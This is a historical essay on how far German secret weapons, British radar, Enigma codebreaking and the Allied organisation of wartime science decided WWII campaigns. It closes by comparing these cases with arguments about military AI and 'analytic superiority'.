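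The British guns and fighters defending against the V-1 got in each other's way at first. In mid-July the British moved the guns from inland to the coast, where gunners could fire freely out to sea while the fighters kept clear. The gunners also had new radar, machines that calculated where to aim, and proximity fuzes, which made a shell explode when it passed close to a target. In their first week on the coast they shot down 17 per cent of the V-1s that entered their zone. By 23 August they were shooting down 60 per cent, and in the last week of the month 74 per cent. On 28 August about a hundred V-1s approached the coast and only four reached London.

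Allied troops then overran the launching ramps in northern France. The Germans launched a few more V-1s at England from bombers, and later from ramps in the Netherlands, but aimed most of the rest at Antwerp, the Belgian port that supplied the Allied armies. V-1s killed about 6,200 people in Britain altogether.

### Operation Crossbow

Crossbow was the Allied campaign against both V-weapons. It began in 1943 with a raid on Peenemünde, the research centre on the Baltic coast, and expanded to factories, storage depots and launch sites. The Germans had built 96 V-1 sites in France, and by May 1944 bombers had destroyed 24 and seriously damaged 58. The Germans switched to simpler sites that were harder to spot, so the bombing delayed the V-1 but did not prevent its use.

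On 16 June 1944 General Dwight Eisenhower, the Allied supreme commander, gave Crossbow targets priority over everything except the urgent needs of the battle in Normandy. *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the official American history, reproduces the order. Carl Spaatz, who commanded the American heavy bombers, complained that this diverted them from attacking German industry. In July and August more than a quarter of the bomber offensive's tonnage went to V-weapon sites, many of them unused. Over the whole war, the Allies dropped about 120,000 tons of bombs on Crossbow targets and lost more than 700 airmen in the campaign.

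The V-1 diverted more Allied effort than the V-2, partly because guns and fighters could shoot it down. An extra gun or fighter squadron could stop more V-1s, so it made sense for Britain to keep adding them, along with some 1,750 barrage balloons around London. No gun or aircraft could stop a V-2 in flight. In March 1945 the British planned to fire shells into its predicted path, but never did because the shells would have fallen on London. The Allies also had little to bomb, because V-2 crews launched from mobile trailers, often on forest roads, and drove away. The Allies therefore used most of those resources elsewhere.

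Germany launched about seven times as many V-1s as V-2s, and began while it still held launch ramps close to London. A British Air Ministry study in November 1944 estimated that the V-1 campaign had cost the Allies nearly four times as much as it cost Germany. By that measure, the V-1 was a reasonable weapon for a country that could no longer send many bombers over England. But the Allies could afford the greater cost because their economies were several times larger than Germany's.

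### The V-2

The V-2 was a rocket 14 metres tall that burned alcohol and liquid oxygen. Its engine ran for about a minute, and the missile then coasted through the edge of space to a target up to 320 km away. It arrived faster than sound, so people on the ground had no warning. The warhead weighed about a tonne, including 910 kg of explosive.

The V-2's range depended mainly on its speed when the engine stopped, and grew roughly with the square of that speed. An error of 1 per cent in speed therefore changed the range by about 2 per cent, or 6 km on a 300 km flight. To land within a kilometre of its target, the missile had to be within about 0.2 per cent of the right speed when the engine stopped, and it also had to be flying in the right direction. Walter Dornberger, the officer in charge of the programme, had planned on errors of less than a kilometre. In March 1945 the Germans fired 11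 V-2s at the Rhine bridge at Remagen, which American troops had captured. The closest missed by at least 450 metres, and one landed about 60 km away.

Germany fired about 1,600 V-2s at Antwerp and 1,360 at London. More than half of those aimed at London fell short of the city's defence region, partly because British intelligence had double agents report that the missiles were flying too far, which led the Germans to shorten their aim. This deception was one of the few countermeasures that worked.

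V-2s killed about 2,750 people in Britain, or about two for each missile fired at the country, compared with about 0.7 for each V-1. But Neufeld says a V-2 cost at least ten times as much to make. For the same money, V-1s therefore killed more than three times as many people in Britain, despite the anti-aircraft guns.

More people died making V-1 and V-2 missiles than were killed by them. The National Museum of the US Air Force's *German V-Weapons* gives an estimated 20,000 deaths in production and more than 15,000 in attacks. The production figure is close to the total death toll of Mittelbau-Dora, a concentration camp whose prisoners dug and worked in an underground factory. Some of those prisoners did other work, so the figure may include deaths unrelated to the missiles. For the V-2 alone, estimates are about 12,000 forced labourers and prisoners who died making it and 9,000 people killed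 in attacks.

### What the V-2 cost

Neufeld's *Hitler, the V-2, and the Battle for Priority, 1939-1943* estimates that the whole V-2 programme cost around two billion marks. That is about 630,000 marks for each missile launched, or about $250,000 at the official pre-war rate of roughly 2.5 marks to the dollar, which is only a rough guide to wartime costs.

An American heavy bomber cost about the same. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The USSBS' Eye on Europe* (2011) puts the price of 34,625 of them at $9.2 billion, or $266,000 each. Allied bombers dropped 2.7 million tons of bombs in 1.44 million sorties, according to the magazine, an average of 1.9 tons per sortie. If bombs were half explosive by weight, an average sortie delivered about as much explosive as one V-2.

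Unlike a V-2, a bomber could usually be used again. At a pessimistic loss rate of 5 per cent per sortie, a bomber makes 20 sorties on average before it is lost, so it delivers about 20 times as much explosive as a V-2 for a similar price. The bomber also needs fuel, bombs, airfields and a trained crew, but these would have to cost many times as much as the aircraft to cancel out this advantage.

The V-2 compares better with the bomber if you ignore development costs. The factory price of a missile fell from 100,000 marks in January 1944 to 50,000 in March 1945. At the lower price, about 13 missiles cost as much as one bomber. Germany also couldn't have expected 20 sorties from a bomber over England in 1944. At a loss rate of 20 per cent, it would get five. By late in the war, with the research already paid for, the V-2 was therefore no longer such a bad way to deliver explosive to London.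 But the low price depended on forced labour, and there were few good military reasons to bombard London at random.

Together, all the V-2s launched carried about as much explosive as 3,200 average bomber sorties, or roughly 0.2 per cent of what the Allied bombers delivered.

The V-weapons used resources that Germany could have put into other weapons. Historians often cite an estimate that these resources could have produced about 24,000 fighters, which they attribute to the US Strategic Bombing Survey, the American investigation into what the bombing had achieved. The Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947), however, says that little V-weapon production came directly out of the aircraft industry, although Hitler's insistence on these weapons sometimes seriously disrupted supplies of labour and materials.

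Germany reported building 45,800 fighters between July 1943 and December 1944, so another 24,000 would have been an increase of about half. But it was already short of fuel and pilots, and the Survey doubted whether the air force could have used all the extra aircraft that Germany would have built without the bombing. Many of the 24,000 would probably have stayed on the ground. Germany therefore gave up less than the number of fighters suggests, unless it could have moved the resources early enough to produce fuel and train pilots as well.

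### Did Hitler delay the V-2?

Neufeld found in the programme's files that Hitler had approved mass production of the V-2 in December 1942. Dornberger wrote after the war that Hitler had held the missile back for years by denying it priority, until a film of a successful launch won him over at a meeting in July 1943. Hitler did say at that meeting that the V-2 could decide the war, but he had already called it revolutionary in August 1941. He said then that if Germany used the missile, it should build hundreds of thousands a year. Planners worked out that this would take the country's entire capacity for making aircraft, and they eventually settled on 5,000 a year without telling Hitler.

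Hitler had cut the programme's steel in November 1939, from 6,000 tons a month to 2,000. This mostly delayed construction of a factory, which the army had started before it had a missile to produce. Development of the missile suffered much less, and the engineer in charge of guidance reported that his section had met almost all its goals in 1940, the worst year for disputes over priority. Neufeld thinks these disputes delayed the missile by a few months at most, plus perhaps a few more because too many projects had top priority at once.

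Most of the delay was technical, so an earlier factory would have produced missiles that didn't work. The first launch, in June 1942, failed, and so did the second. The third missile flew 190 km in October, but in the winter of 1943–44 missiles were still breaking up as they fell back through the atmosphere. By mid-March 1944 only four of 26 launched from a test site in Poland had reached the target area satisfactorily.

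Dornberger also presented the programme as a race, telling his superiors that other powers were developing long-range rockets and that Germany had to keep its lead. For example, he took the lack of news about the American rocket pioneer Robert Goddard since 1938 as a sign of a secret military project. Almost everyone involved seems to have believed these claims, but Neufeld found no good intelligence behind them, and the United States had no comparable missile programme.

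### The Me 262

The Me 262 was about 150 km/h faster than the best Allied propeller fighters and carried four heavy cannon. It was also much more practical than the rocket-powered Me 163, an even faster German fighter that used up its fuel in five minutes and then had to glide home. Allied pilots learned to wait for the Me 163 to run out of fuel.

Its main weakness was the engine. A jet turbine spins in very hot gas, and the best alloys for it need nickel and chromium, which Germany lacked. Engineers used ordinary steel with a protective coating for some hot parts and cooled the turbine blades with air, but the engines still often lasted only 10 to 25 hours. Neufeld says that mechanics had to overhaul them every few flight hours to prevent catastrophic failure. The engines also responded slowly to the throttle, so a pilot coming in to land could not quickly speed up and escape. Allied fighters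 patrolled near the airfields to catch jets as they landed.

Many German generals blamed Hitler for the delay, because in May 1944 he insisted on using the aircraft as a fast bomber. Messerschmitt, the company that built it, blamed the Air Ministry. The US Strategic Bombing Survey thought the company's complaint might have been fair if the airframe had been the only problem. The aircraft first flew on jet engines alone in July 1942, and the ministry approved production in June 1943. But the engine wasn't ready for mass production until June 1944, and Messerschmitt didn't get large deliveries until October. By the end of the war the company had received about 3,000 engines, enough for 1,500 twin-engined aircraft with no spares, which is close to the number it built. Hitler's order led to some early aircraft being misused, but it can't have delayed production by much.

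After that, shortages of fuel and pilots became the bigger constraints. Many Me 262s never reached a combat unit, and bombing had wrecked the railways that moved parts and fuel. In one of their largest attacks, on 18 March 1945, 37 of the jets attacked more than 1,200 American bombers and over 600 escorts. They shot down about a dozen bombers and lost three jets, an impressive result for 37 fighters but only about 1 per cent of the American bombers.

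### The Type XXI

The Type XXI could travel more than twice as fast under water as earlier U-boats because it had a streamlined hull and about three times their battery capacity. It could also recharge its batteries just below the surface by using a snorkel, a tube that drew in air for the diesel engines. Staying submerged helped protect it from the aircraft that had defeated the wolf packs.

Germany skipped the prototype to save time. Steel firms, many of them inland and new to shipbuilding, made each hull in eight sections, and three shipyards welded the sections together. Some sections did not fit properly, so the yards reworked them, which used up much of the time prefabrication should have saved. Workers launched the first boat in April 1944, in time for Hitler's birthday, but it was far from finished and went straight back into dock.

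Even well-made Type XXI submarines would have been late. Allied bombers hit the shipyards and the canals used to carry the huge hull sections. Mines in the Baltic interrupted training, and crews needed months to learn to handle such a different boat. In March 1945, Soviet troops captured Danzig, which had one of the three assembly yards. Two Type XXIs had begun war patrols when Germany surrendered, and neither had sunk a ship. Hitler had little to do with this failure, since he had backed the programme from the summer of 1943.

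### Would they have won the war if they had come sooner?

Germany would have had to solve very different problems to get each weapon a year earlier. The V-2 needed reliable guidance and a body that survived re-entry, and the Me 262 needed a better engine. The navy had little reason to rush the Type XXI submarine before its older boats failed in May 1943. Better decisions by Hitler would not have solved most of these problems.

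The V-1 is the weapon that could most plausibly have helped Germany more if it had arrived earlier, because it was simple and Germany had hoped to start using it in January 1944. At that point, the British would have lacked most of the equipment that they used to defeat it in August. Eisenhower worried that V-weapons might disrupt preparations for the invasion of Normandy. The V-1 was only accurate enough to hit a city, so it would have struggled to stop an invasion assembling along much of the south coast, but thousands of them falling around Portsmouth and Southampton might have delayed the landings.

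Several hundred reliable Me 262s at the start of 1944 could have done more. They would have arrived during the air battle over Germany that Gray considers so important, and might have forced the Americans to stop daylight raids for a time. An Allied invasion without control of the air would have been very dangerous. But Germany's advantage might not have lasted long, because Britain had its own jet fighter, the Meteor, in service by July 1944.

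Neither of these would probably have changed who won. Neufeld thinks Germany had already lost the war by the end of 1941, because Hitler had gone to war with the Soviet Union and the United States while still fighting Britain. The Soviet army had been driving the Germans back since 1943, and none of the four weapons would have done much to stop it. A longer war in Europe would also have lasted into the summer of 1945, when the United States had atomic bombs.

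### Later arsenals

The German engineers were right that some of this technology would transform warfare. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* lists radar, long-range missiles and the atomic bomb as the war's three new "secret weapons" of the first importance. Of the three, Germany was first to develop and use only the long-range missile. The V-1 foreshadowed later cruise missiles, and both the American and Soviet navies borrowed heavily from the Type XXI submarine after the war.

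The V-2 had the largest influence. Neufeld traces the American, Soviet and French missile programmes mainly to German rocket technology, and says Peenemünde laid the foundation for both the intercontinental missile and the rockets that launch spacecraft. A one-tonne warhead that misses by 6 km is nearly useless against a factory, but the same miss matters much less if the warhead can destroy a city. Germany never combined the V-2 with an atomic bomb, because its leaders did not think a bomb was feasible before the end of the war.

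Germany's enemies therefore benefited more from the weapons than Germany did, because they got the designs and many of the engineers without paying for the development. Wernher von Braun, who led the V-2's engineers, surrendered to American troops in May 1945 and was soon building missiles for the US Army.

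## Can better information decide a campaign?

A state can also gain an advantage by learning where the enemy is and what it plans to do. In the Second World War, Britain did this with radar, which locates aircraft by bouncing radio waves off them, and by reading coded German messages. This information probably decided the Battle of Britain in 1940, and it saved many ships in the Atlantic in 1941. It helped much less where Britain lacked the forces to act on it.

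### A raid in 1940

In August 1940, Chain Home, a line of radar stations along the British coast, could detect aircraft up to about 100 miles away, so it often picked up German bombers while they were still gathering over northern France. The operators could measure a raid's distance to within a kilometre or so, but their estimate of its direction could be 12 degrees out. At 60 miles, that error would put the bombers about 12 miles from their true position.

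The stations telephoned their readings to a filter room at the headquarters of Fighter Command, the part of the Royal Air Force (RAF) that defended Britain. If two stations reported their distance from the same raid, the staff could draw a circle around each station and look for where the circles crossed. They also merged duplicate reports and picked out British aircraft.

The filter room passed each track to operations rooms, where plotters pushed counters across a map. The counters' colours matched five-minute segments on a clock, so everyone could see how old a report was. A group controller, in charge of a large region such as south-east England, decided which squadrons to send. Sector controllers, who each looked after a few airfields, then guided the fighters by radio. Chain Home faced out to sea, so once the bombers crossed the coast, volunteers of the Observer Corps tracked them by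 eye and ear and telephoned in their reports.

Sector controllers used a quick method called the Tizzy angle, after the scientist Henry Tizard, to choose a course that would meet the bombers. The controller drew a line on the map between the fighters and the bombers, measured the angle between it and the bombers' course, and sent the fighters off at the same angle from their end of the line. The line and the two courses form a triangle with two equal sides, so aircraft flying at the same speed reach the third corner together. If they start 40 miles apart and the angle is 30 degrees, each flies 23 miles, which takes about six minutes at 240 miles an hour.

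*From Data to Victory* (Goldman and Grossman, 2026) credits this method with raising the interception rate to about 90 per cent and saving several minutes each time. That rate applies only when the controller knew the bombers' height, which Chain Home often got wrong. The minutes mattered because a Spitfire squadron needed about 15 minutes to take off and climb to 20,000 feet, while bombers could cross the narrowest part of the Channel in about six.

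### Why Germany had no equivalent

Without early warning, Fighter Command would have had to keep aircraft in the air all day. Suppose a squadron of 12 fighters can fly four one-hour patrols a day. Covering one stretch of coast for 16 hours of daylight then takes four squadrons, and a raid there meets only 12 fighters. Ten stretches would take 40 squadrons, which is most of what Fighter Command had. With radar, those squadrons could wait on the ground with full tanks, and several could meet the same raid.

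German radar was good. The Freya early-warning set was smaller than Chain Home, mobile, and more accurate in measuring direction. In December 1939 it detected 22 British bombers off the German coast, and German fighters shot down 12. But Germany had few sets, and its navy and air force ran separate reporting networks.

Germany had also built its air force mainly to attack, so it had less reason to plan how to defend its own cities. Britain had worried about bombing since the German raids of the First World War, and by 1918 London had observers, telephone lines and a control room with a map table. When radar arrived, the British had somewhere to send its reports. They still had to test and rearrange the system in the late 1930s, because information was often out of date by the time it reached the fighters. Germany built its own system of radar and ground control from 1940 onwards, in response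 to British bombing.

### How much did radar matter in the Battle of Britain?

Britain had other advantages. Between June and September 1940 its factories built about 470 fighters a month, while Germany built about 190 Messerschmitt 109s, its main fighter. Trained pilots were scarcer than aircraft, but a British pilot who parachuted to safety could be flying again the next day, whereas a German pilot who did so over England was taken prisoner.

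The Germans also chose their targets badly. They attacked several radar stations on 12 August and put one out of action for days, but soon stopped the attacks because the other stations seemed to recover quickly. They bombed airfields that Fighter Command wasn't using, and on 7 September they switched their main effort to London, which relieved the damaged sector stations. German intelligence knew that ground controllers were guiding British fighters, but concluded that this would tie the fighters to their home areas and prevent them from massing.

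Codebreaking contributed almost nothing to this battle. Hinsley (1992), in *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, finds no substance in claims that it helped. Ultra was the British codename for intelligence from the enemy's more important ciphers. Hinsley had worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, and later became the official historian of British intelligence.

Radar and the control system were probably the hardest of these advantages to replace. Without them, extra fighters would have been much less useful, because they might have spent the day on patrol or been caught on the ground. If the Germans had kept bombing the sector stations, Fighter Command could have pulled back north of London, beyond the range of most German fighters, and returned to oppose an invasion. It's less clear that radar saved Britain from defeat in the war, because an invasion fleet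 would still have had to get past the Royal Navy.

### Breaking Enigma

The Germans enciphered many of their radio messages on Enigma, a machine that looked like a typewriter with lamps. Pressing a key sent current through a plugboard and three wired rotors and lit up a different letter. At least one rotor turned with each key press, which changed the substitution for the next letter. A naval operator used three rotors from a set of eight, which allowed 336 arrangements (8 × 7 × 6), and each arrangement had 17,576 starting positions. The plugboard, which swapped up to ten pairs of letters, multiplied the possibilities by about 150 trillion.

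Polish mathematicians worked out the wiring of the German army's Enigma machine before the war, with help from documents that a German traitor had sold to France, and shared their results in 1939. The British still had to find the settings, which usually changed every day. Enigma never turned a letter into itself, so if they guessed that a message contained a stock phrase, they could rule out any position where a letter of the phrase matched the letter in the cipher text. A machine called the bombe then ran through the rotor positions and rejected those that led to a contradiction, such as connecting one letter to two others on the plugboard.

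Once the codebreakers had a day's settings for a key, they could read everything else sent in that key that day. But the Germans used dozens of keys at once, and the naval ones were especially hard to break. In May 1941 the Royal Navy captured an Enigma machine and its instructions from a submarine, U-110, and from then on Bletchley could read the main U-boat messages, at first with little delay.

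*Ultra and the Battle of the Atlantic* (Beesly, Rohwer and Knowles, 1977) describes how Bletchley sent the decrypts to the Admiralty's Operational Intelligence Centre, where a tracking room combined them with sightings and radio bearings to estimate where each U-boat was. The Admiralty then recommended new routes for convoys. This had to be done quickly because a report more than 48 hours old was usually useful only as background.

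In the First World War the Admiralty had no such centre. On the night after Jutland its codebreakers decoded a message showing the German fleet's route home, but the operations staff did not see its importance and never told Jellicoe. Commanders could still overrule good analysis in the Second World War. In July 1942 the head of the navy, Admiral Sir Dudley Pound, rejected his intelligence officer's correct judgement that the battleship *Tirpitz* had not left port to attack convoy PQ 17. He ordered the convoy to scatter, and German aircraft and U-boats sank about two-thirds of its merchant ships.

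Chance could also spoil a good plan. In October 1941 the Admiralty used decrypts to steer convoy SC 48 around a group of U-boats near Greenland. One U-boat, on its way to a new position, ran into the convoy anyway and called in others, and they sank nine ships.

### Ten months without decrypts

In February 1942 the German navy gave its Atlantic U-boats a new key, with a fourth rotor in the machine. Bletchley couldn't read it until December. This comes close to an experiment on the value of decrypts, and Rohwer, a German naval historian, compared how often U-boats intercepted convoys in the North Atlantic before, during and after the gap:

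| Period | Access to U-boat messages | Share of convoys intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| June–August 1941 | little delay | 4% |
| September–December 1941 | short delays | 18% |
| July–December 1942 | almost none | 34% |
| January 1943 | often little delay | 20% |

He left out the first half of 1942, when most of the U-boats were off the American coast. Many of that year's losses happened there, but convoys would have helped those ships more than decrypts.

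Rohwer found only slightly more U-boats on the convoy routes in late 1942 than in late 1941, so the number of U-boats alone doesn't explain the increase. But the Germans were also reading Allied convoy messages, increasingly so in 1942. A US Navy study, *Effects on U-Boat Performance of Intelligence from Decryption of Allied Communication* (1954), estimated that timely decrypts doubled the rate at which U-boats found convoys. The rise from 18 to 34 per cent is slightly less than a doubling, so German codebreaking could in principle account for much of it.

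In January 1943, U-boats found a smaller share of the convoys than in the second half of 1942, even though their average number had risen from 24 to 40 and German codebreaking was approaching its peak. That is hard to explain unless the Allied decrypts made a large difference, although the weather that winter was also very bad. The Naval History and Heritage Command, the US Navy's history office, says that convoy losses in the second half of 1942 were three times those of a year earlier, and attributes the increase only "partly" to the lost decrypts.

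Even without decrypts, two-thirds of the convoys crossed without the U-boats finding them. Of the convoys the U-boats did find, more than half shook them off, mostly with the help of direction finding.

Decrypts also became less useful as the number of U-boats grew. A convoy can only avoid a patrol line if there is a gap, and by early March 1943 there were about 60 U-boats on the convoy routes. The British historian John Keegan points out in *The Battle of the Atlantic* (2007) that the worst convoy battles of 1943 took place in months when the British were frequently reading Enigma in real time. The Allies won that spring by fighting the U-boats with aircraft and escorts, which they sent out partly on the basis of decrypts.

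### Crete

On 20 May 1941 German troops landed on Crete by parachute and glider. The defenders, under General Bernard Freyberg, had read the plan of attack in detail beforehand. They also outnumbered the Germans, with over 40,000 men against about 22,000. However, many had just escaped from mainland Greece without their heavy weapons, they had few radios, and the RAF had withdrawn its last fighters the day before the landing. The Germans captured an airfield at Maleme on the second day and began flying in reinforcements, and by 1 June they held the island.

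The Germans won, but because of the warning they lost so many paratroops and transport aircraft that Hitler ordered no more airborne attacks on that scale.

Critics also fault Freyberg for keeping too many troops near the beaches in case of a landing from the sea. If he had put another battalion or two at Maleme, the Germans might have failed. In a 1993 talk, also called *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, Hinsley recalled that people at Bletchley felt strongly that commanders had not used their work properly at Crete. With more evidence available, he thought that view was possibly wrong. Freyberg knew roughly where the paratroops would land, but he had very little to stop German aircraft from bombing his men.

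A year later in Libya, the British learned from decrypts a month in advance that Rommel would attack, but not how, and he won the battle of Gazala.

### Did Ultra shorten the war by years?

Hinsley concluded in 1993 that Ultra had shortened the war in Europe by at least two years and probably by four. His argument has three main steps:

1. In 1942 decrypts allowed the British to find and sink Rommel's supply ships. Without them, Rommel would have taken Egypt, and the Allies would have needed at least another year to conquer North Africa.
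2. Without decrypts in 1941 and 1943, the U-boats would have sunk so much shipping that the Allies could not have invaded France in 1944.
3. A later invasion would have been harder, because Germany would have finished its coastal defences and brought more V-weapons and new submarines into use. The Allies might have had to wait until 1946, and would then have needed longer to reach Germany.

There is good evidence for parts of this. General Claude Auchinleck, who commanded the British forces in the Middle East, thought Rommel would certainly have reached Cairo without Ultra. In the second half of August 1942, attacks guided by decrypts destroyed 41 per cent of the fuel sent to Rommel. Before the Normandy landings, the Allies had identified and located all 58 German divisions in the west, with only two errors that mattered in the fighting.

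The total is much harder to defend. By August 1945 the United States had atomic bombs, and a European war lasting four years longer would have continued until 1949. When someone in the audience raised this, Hinsley replied that proper counterfactual history couldn't really take the bomb into account, though he thought the chances of the Allies using it on Germany were quite high. But any estimate of how long the war would have lasted has to include the bomb. Hinsley also left open what the Soviet army would have done in the meantime. It might have reached Berlin without an Allied landing in France.

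The Allies would also have acted differently without decrypts. For example, a worse shipping crisis would have given them a strong reason to close the Atlantic air gap sooner.

Rohwer ranked Ultra first among the causes of the victory over the U-boats in spring 1943, but thought that without it the turning point would have come "months, perhaps many months, later". Patrick Beesly, a former deputy head of the Admiralty's tracking room, also thought the Allies would have won without it, but later and at greater cost. A delay of several months to a year therefore seems more plausible than one of two to four years. Even Hinsley believed the Allies would have won without Ultra, so it was not decisive in the strict sense.

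### Losing an information advantage

An information advantage can disappear when its owner uses it. If the Germans had realised the British were reading Enigma, they could have changed their procedures. Hinsley explained that before the British attacked a supply ship in the Mediterranean, an aircraft or submarine had to "discover" it and send a sighting report for the enemy to intercept. He said the Germans and Italians came to believe Britain had 400 submarines there when it had 25. In the Atlantic, German investigators blamed British radar instead of their own cipher.

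Radar was harder to hide and fairly easy to confuse. On the night of 24 July 1943, nearly 800 British bombers attacked Hamburg and dropped bundles of paper strips coated with aluminium foil. Each strip was about half the wavelength of the main German gun and fighter-control radar, so the strips reflected its signals strongly and filled the screens with false echoes. The British lost 12 bombers, or 1.5 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent on earlier raids against the city.

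Britain had held the foil strips back for more than a year for fear that Germany would copy them, while Germany had developed the same thing and was holding it back for the same reason. After Hamburg, the Germans sent fighters to hunt by the light of searchlights and fires, then fitted night fighters with a new radar that used longer waves, which the strips did not disturb. On 30 March 1944 the British lost 95 of 795 bombers on a raid against Nuremberg, although bright moonlight also helped the defenders. In July a German night fighter carrying the new radar landed in England by mistake, and the British began dropping strips of the right length to jam it.

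Israel's attack on Syrian air defences in 1982 was far more one-sided. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Bekaa Valley War* (2002), Israel had lost 50 aircraft in the first three days of the 1973 war, many of them to Soviet-made anti-aircraft missiles. It then spent years looking for a way to counter the missiles. By June 1982 Syria had 19 missile batteries in and around the Bekaa Valley in Lebanon, and Israeli crews had practised for months on dummy sites in the desert.

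On 9 June, Israeli drones with cameras showed commanders where the batteries were, including the mobile ones. Other drones flew in to make the Syrians switch on their radars, and Israeli aircraft then fired missiles that homed in on the signals. Within two hours the Israelis had destroyed all 19 batteries, or 17 by other accounts, without losing an aircraft. Syrian fighter pilots depended on controllers on the ground, as RAF pilots had in 1940. Israel jammed their radios, so they arrived with little idea of where to go. Israel shot down 82 aircraft in three days and lost none in air combat, although its air force commander, David Ivry, later called this "mainly luck".

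Syria had no comparable electronic warfare, so this is weak evidence about a war between peers. It also didn't decide the war in Lebanon, which dragged on with mixed results for Israel. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Syria saw little point in challenging the Israeli air force again and bought Scuds, ballistic missiles distantly derived from the V-2.

### From radar to AI

Goldman, a strategist at the US National Security Agency, and Grossman, a data scientist at the University of Chicago, use Britain's air defence as a precedent for military AI. They argue that armed forces should aim for "analytic superiority" rather than compete to have the most advanced AI model. Analytic superiority means being better than the enemy at collecting data, building models from it and using those models in military systems, while interfering with the enemy's efforts to do the same.

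Their main recent example is the drone war in Ukraine. An operator flies a small attack drone by watching video from its camera, but jamming can cut the radio link as the drone nears its target. In 2024 Ukraine began using drones with a simple image model. The operator marks a target, such as a tank, before the drone reaches the jamming. The model then finds the part of each video frame that best matches the marked target, and the drone steers towards it. More expensive weapons had used this technique since the 1970s. In 2025 Russia regained an advantage with drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming doesn't affect.

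They also point out that small, specialised models found some of the same software vulnerabilities as Mythos, an advanced model that the AI company Anthropic produced in 2026. This supports their view that a "good enough" model is often sufficient, but it doesn't show how many vulnerabilities only the larger model could have found. Those could matter a great deal to a state planning the kind of cyber attack Mitre described. Such a state would also have Bletchley's problem, because the enemy can repair a weakness once an attack has revealed it.

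The comparison between British and German radar in 1940 fits their argument well. They go further and say that AGI "does not provide advantage in warfare" while analytic superiority does, and that a working model in the field always beats a better one in the laboratory. That is true if the better model stays in the laboratory. But they define AGI as the ability to understand or learn any intellectual task that a person can, and working out the Tizzy angle and organising a filter room were intellectual tasks. An AI that met their definition could presumably also help design the system around it. It would still need sensors, aircraft, and commanders willing to act on its advice. It would also need data about the enemy, which Goldman and Grossman think is in short supply for warfare.

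## What did the Allies gain by organising science for war?

Radar and codebreaking were parts of a much larger effort. Between 1940 and 1945, Britain and the United States put most of their leading scientists to work on military problems. This led to many useful inventions, from radar sets small enough for aircraft to mass-produced penicillin. Many people expect AGI to provide a general advantage in invention, and this effort is the closest historical precedent. The inventions made Allied forces much more effective, but they probably did not decide who won. The Allies also produced far more than their enemies, and the Soviet army had stopped the German advance before most of the inventions arrived.

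### The Tizard Mission

By the summer of 1940 Britain had more promising inventions than it could develop or manufacture. Henry Tizard, the Air Ministry's chief scientific adviser, proposed showing them to Canada and the still neutral United States in exchange for help with research and production. Churchill approved the plan in August. A British mission took blueprints, manuals, circuit diagrams and a cavity magnetron to Washington. The magnetron produced powerful radio waves with a wavelength of about 10 cm.

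Short waves matter because a radar beam's width depends on the wavelength divided by the antenna's width. A dish one metre across can focus 10 cm waves into a beam of about six degrees. British airborne radar in 1940 used waves of 1.5 metres, which would have needed a dish 15 metres across to form a beam that narrow. Without a narrow beam, echoes from the ground drowned out the faint echo of a distant aircraft. But no tube in use could produce much power at 10 cm.

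In a magnetron, a heated rod in the middle of a copper block gives off electrons, and a magnet bends their paths so that they circle the rod. As the electrons sweep past cavities cut into the block, they make electric currents in the cavities oscillate, a bit like air blown across the top of a bottle. John Randall and Harry Boot first ran their magnetron at Birmingham University in February 1940, and it produced 400 watts. By August, engineers at the General Electric Company in London had a version that produced about 10,000 watts in short pulses.

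*The Invention of the Cavity Magnetron and Its Introduction into Canada* (Redhead, 2001) describes how the gift almost caused a quarrel. Bell Telephone Laboratories X-rayed the tube and found eight cavities where the British drawings showed six. The Americans suspected a trick, until an engineer in London remembered that he had changed the design and forgotten to update the drawings. Bell delivered its first five copies by 2 December, eight weeks after testing the original. By the end of the war, factories in the United States and Canada had made well over a million magnetrons.

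Others had built cavity magnetrons before Randall and Boot, and at least four countries had the basic idea before the United States began mass production. Arthur Samuel of Bell had filed a patent on a four-cavity magnetron in 1934, and he was among the Bell experts who met the British in October 1940. Soviet engineers had got 300 watts from a similar device by 1937, and a Japanese company had reached 500 watts by 1939. The British design could handle much more power. In 1941 the Japanese company built a prototype very like the first British production model, but it made few because it lacked factories and material for the magnets.

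Germany learned of the device in February 1943, when a British bomber crashed near Rotterdam and the charge meant to destroy its radar failed to go off. Redhead says the Germans copied the magnetron very quickly, including its type number. In 1944 they captured an American set that used 3 cm waves, and by early 1945 they were producing a copy of its magnetron. But each time they were copying something the Allies had already been using.

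### From a tube to a radar set

The magnetron was only one component of a radar system. In November 1940 about 20 scientists began work at the misleadingly named Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The laboratory grew to nearly 4,000 people and worked on more than 100 radar systems. Some of these systems helped aircraft find surfaced U-boats, some showed bomber crews a rough map of the ground through cloud, and others aimed anti-aircraft guns.

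The scientists expected to hand working models to manufacturers and move on. But few companies had any experience with radar, and hundreds of subcontractors needed specifications, test instruments and sometimes new ways of packing the parts. Manufacturers sent their own engineers to the laboratory, and its researchers followed each set into the factory and then to the front. By 1945 the armed forces had bought more than $3 billion of radar.

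### The Office of Scientific Research and Development

A new agency funded the MIT laboratory. In June 1940 Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution of Washington, brought President Roosevelt a one-page proposal for a committee of scientists to work on weapons. A year later the committee became part of the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which also covered medicine and the work of turning research into equipment. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, by the economists Gross and Sampat (2022), describes how OSRD operated.

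Bush's committee started with eight members and no laboratories, and decided to pay universities and companies to do the research. Specialists in each field discussed problems with military officers and wrote short proposals, and the committee voted on these every week. Contracts stated a goal in general terms and left the method to the researchers. They often ran for only six months, with an informal understanding that good work would continue. Laboratories usually started work weeks or months before anyone signed. Several companies refused the first version of the contract because the government would have decided who owned any patents. The revised version let companies patent their inventions and let the government use them for defence free of charge.

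Spending rose from $6.2 million in the first year to $142.5 million in the third, and eventually to $536 million on well over 2,000 contracts. The agency itself never had more than about 1,500 staff. By October 1941 its projects had already involved 78 per cent of America's top physicists. It gave contracts to whoever could do the work fastest, so ten states received 90 per cent of the money.

At the exchange rate used earlier, Germany's V-2 programme cost about $800 million, more than OSRD spent in total. The comparison favours OSRD, because the V-2 figure includes building the missiles, whereas the US Army and Navy paid separately to manufacture what OSRD developed. OSRD's total also excludes most of the spending on the atomic bomb, which came after it had handed that research to the Army by 1943. Even so, the research was cheap relative to the war, which cost the United States roughly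 $300 billion. OSRD accounted for about 0.2 per cent of that.

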